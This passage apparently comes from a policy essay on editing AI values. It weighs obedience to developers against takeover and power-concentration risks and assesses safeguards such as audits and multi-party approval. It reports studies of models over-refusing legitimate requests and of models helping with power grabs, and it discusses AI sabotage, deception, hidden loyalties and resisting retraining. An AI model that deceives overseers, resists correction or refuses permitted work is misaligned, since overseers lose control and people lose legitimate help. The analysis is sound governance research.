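The example evaluates all edits together, but developers choose them one at a time. With V_L = 0.3, an edit against sabotage that lowers p by 0.02 and leaves q unchanged is worth +0.017. An ideological edit that raises q by 0.03 and leaves p unchanged is worth −0.019. A society that could separate the two kinds would allow the first and restrict the second without having to decide whether editing is good overall.

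One way to start is to sort edits by subject. Those about deception, sabotage and cheating would count as protective, and those about views on immigration, religion or the ruling party would count as contested. This works for clear cases. Almost any developer, whatever its politics, wants its model to report test results truthfully, and a chatbot's opinion of a president has little to do with whether AI systems will seize power.

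It works less well when an edit protects some people and not others. A developer could stop its model from deceiving the developer but leave it willing to deceive the public. That edit would count as "against deception", and so would one that also protected the public. Similarly, an edit that stops a model from sabotaging its operator's work also stops it from obstructing an operator who is staging a coup.

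A better test is whether the controller's opponents would accept the edit in the controller's own model. They would probably welcome an edit that made the model honest with everyone, including auditors, but object to one that made it honest only with its developer. The test can fail, because opponents may reject a useful safeguard out of distrust or accept a bias they share. Still, it draws attention to who gains power from the edit, which can be hard to see when the edit is described as a safety measure.

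An edit approved as protective can have ideological side effects, even if its target is well chosen. The experiments on moral foundations suggest that steering a model toward respect for authority can also make it more conservative. Regulators would therefore need to classify edits by their measured effects as well as their stated purpose, but current measurements often miss effects on neighbouring values.

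### Obedience to the controller

Obedience protects against AI takeover but also adds to the risk of lock-in. An AI system that follows its developer's instructions and accepts shutdown is less likely to take over, so making it more obedient lowers p. It also gives the controller workers who never refuse. The forum post *Extreme power concentration* describes a scenario in which alignment succeeds, AI reliably does what its operators want, and the operators gain immense power because they need other people less and less. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks AI takeover as the most pressing problem, but warns that some of the same dynamics could let the humans who control AI seize power.

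*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes corrigible agents, which defer to their legitimate principals (the people entitled to direct them), from submissive agents, which follow any instruction, even a malicious one. The problem of building an agent that accepts legitimate authority and also resists misuse is still unsolved.

Part of the answer may be for a model to accept correction without agreeing to help with every request. It could let its developer switch it off or retrain it, yet openly refuse to plan a coup. Such a model need not deceive or resist anyone, so it might be almost as safe as a fully obedient one. But the developer could then edit out the refusal, and the model would accept that edit like any other correction. If it resisted, it would be doing what people fear from a misaligned AI.

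The outcome therefore depends on who may authorise a correction. A model's developer, the deploying organisation and the user may each have some claim to direct it, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* treats the choice between them as partly a question of governance. If obedience to the developer alone lowered p by 0.05 but raised q by 0.10, the change would be −0.0235, with V_L = 0.3 and the other inputs as before. If requiring several parties to approve each correction limited the rise in q to 0.04, with the same effect on p, the change would be +0.0164.

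Obedience is most useful while nobody can verify an AI system's values, because developers then need a way to correct mistakes they haven't foreseen. Better interpretability could reduce that need. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends work on giving AI good values as well as on corrigibility and control. Davidson points out that obedience and good values can fail separately, so good values would also provide a second safeguard if obedience failed. But somebody has to choose those values, so relying more on them and less on obedience would shift some disputes from who controls AI systems to what they should value.

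### Safeguards and the terms they change

**Published edit records** mainly lower b. A useful record would state what an edit was meant to change, who approved it and how it affected other values. A dishonest controller could leave an edit out, but an auditor with both versions of the model could look for differences that the record doesn't explain. Publication can also reduce a. If a developer releases the exact vector that strengthens a safeguard, someone with the model's weights can subtract it. It would be safer to publish the edit's purpose and test results and give the vector only to auditors.

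**Approval by several parties** also lowers b, but it slows editing. Suppose each of three reviewers would wrongly approve a harmful edit 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will approve it only 0.8 per cent of the time. But if each would approve a good edit 90 per cent of the time, all three will approve it only 73 per cent of the time, which reduces a. A developer could limit this reduction by letting one reviewer approve an urgent safety edit temporarily. Independence is harder to arrange, since three reviewers whom the same government can dismiss may all decide the same way.

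**Expiry dates** stop a temporary edit from becoming permanent through neglect. Forethought proposes clauses requiring governments to renew major laws and treaties, particularly on digital rights and resources in space, and the same idea could apply to edits. A contested edit might lapse after two years unless a new set of reviewers approved it. But letting an edit against sabotage lapse would be foolish, because p would rise again. Expiry dates are also weak against a controller that has gained enough power to renew its own edits, so they work best early on.

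**Outside audits** can make b negative if auditors have enough access to find hidden control. Ball and Hackemann suggest extending the EU AI Act, which already requires developers to disclose training methods and data to the authorities. They also want standard tests for political bias and suppressed information that work without a developer's cooperation. Those tests matter most when the developer is beyond the reach of the law or the state is the controller. They can expose a broad slant but would probably miss a narrow secret loyalty.

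**Competing models** lower b by giving people alternatives. Ball and Hackemann compare them to a varied press, in which readers get closer to neutrality by using several sources than by looking for a perfectly neutral one. Competition may also raise V_L, since values locked in by several powers would leave more room for trade than values locked in by one. But it also raises p. If one developer has a 2 per cent chance of causing a takeover, five independent developers with the same chance have a combined risk of about 9.6 per cent. Competition looks better when developers share safety methods and meet the same minimum standards while differing on contested values.

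**Models that refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power** would lower b by making the controller's workforce less dependable. Current models refuse only some of the time. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, on requests for help with gaining or removing power, with their reasoning switched off. When the user wanted to take power from someone else, the models refused 23.6 per cent of the time on average. They refused 13.8 per cent of the time when the target was an individual and 41.3 per cent when it was a whole society, so even when the target was a society they usually gave some useful help.

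These figures don't measure how often models assist coups, because the requests specified no means, came from several contexts that included fiction and ordinary work, and covered gains of power that could be legitimate. A model that refused all of them would be of little use to someone competing for a promotion. Models were somewhat more willing to help weaken the United States or its allies than China or its allies, but the refusal rates differed by less than two percentage points. Models also refused AI agents more often than humans, which is encouraging for anyone worried about takeover.

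Refusing only illegitimate seizures of power requires a model to judge legitimacy, and models seem poor at acting on such judgements. Pattison and Manuali (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked 18 model configurations for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4 per cent of these requests. They engaged with the reasons against the rule in 57.5 per cent of cases, but often declined to help anyway. A model that behaves this way might refuse to help overthrow an elected government, then treat the new rulers' decrees as binding after the coup.
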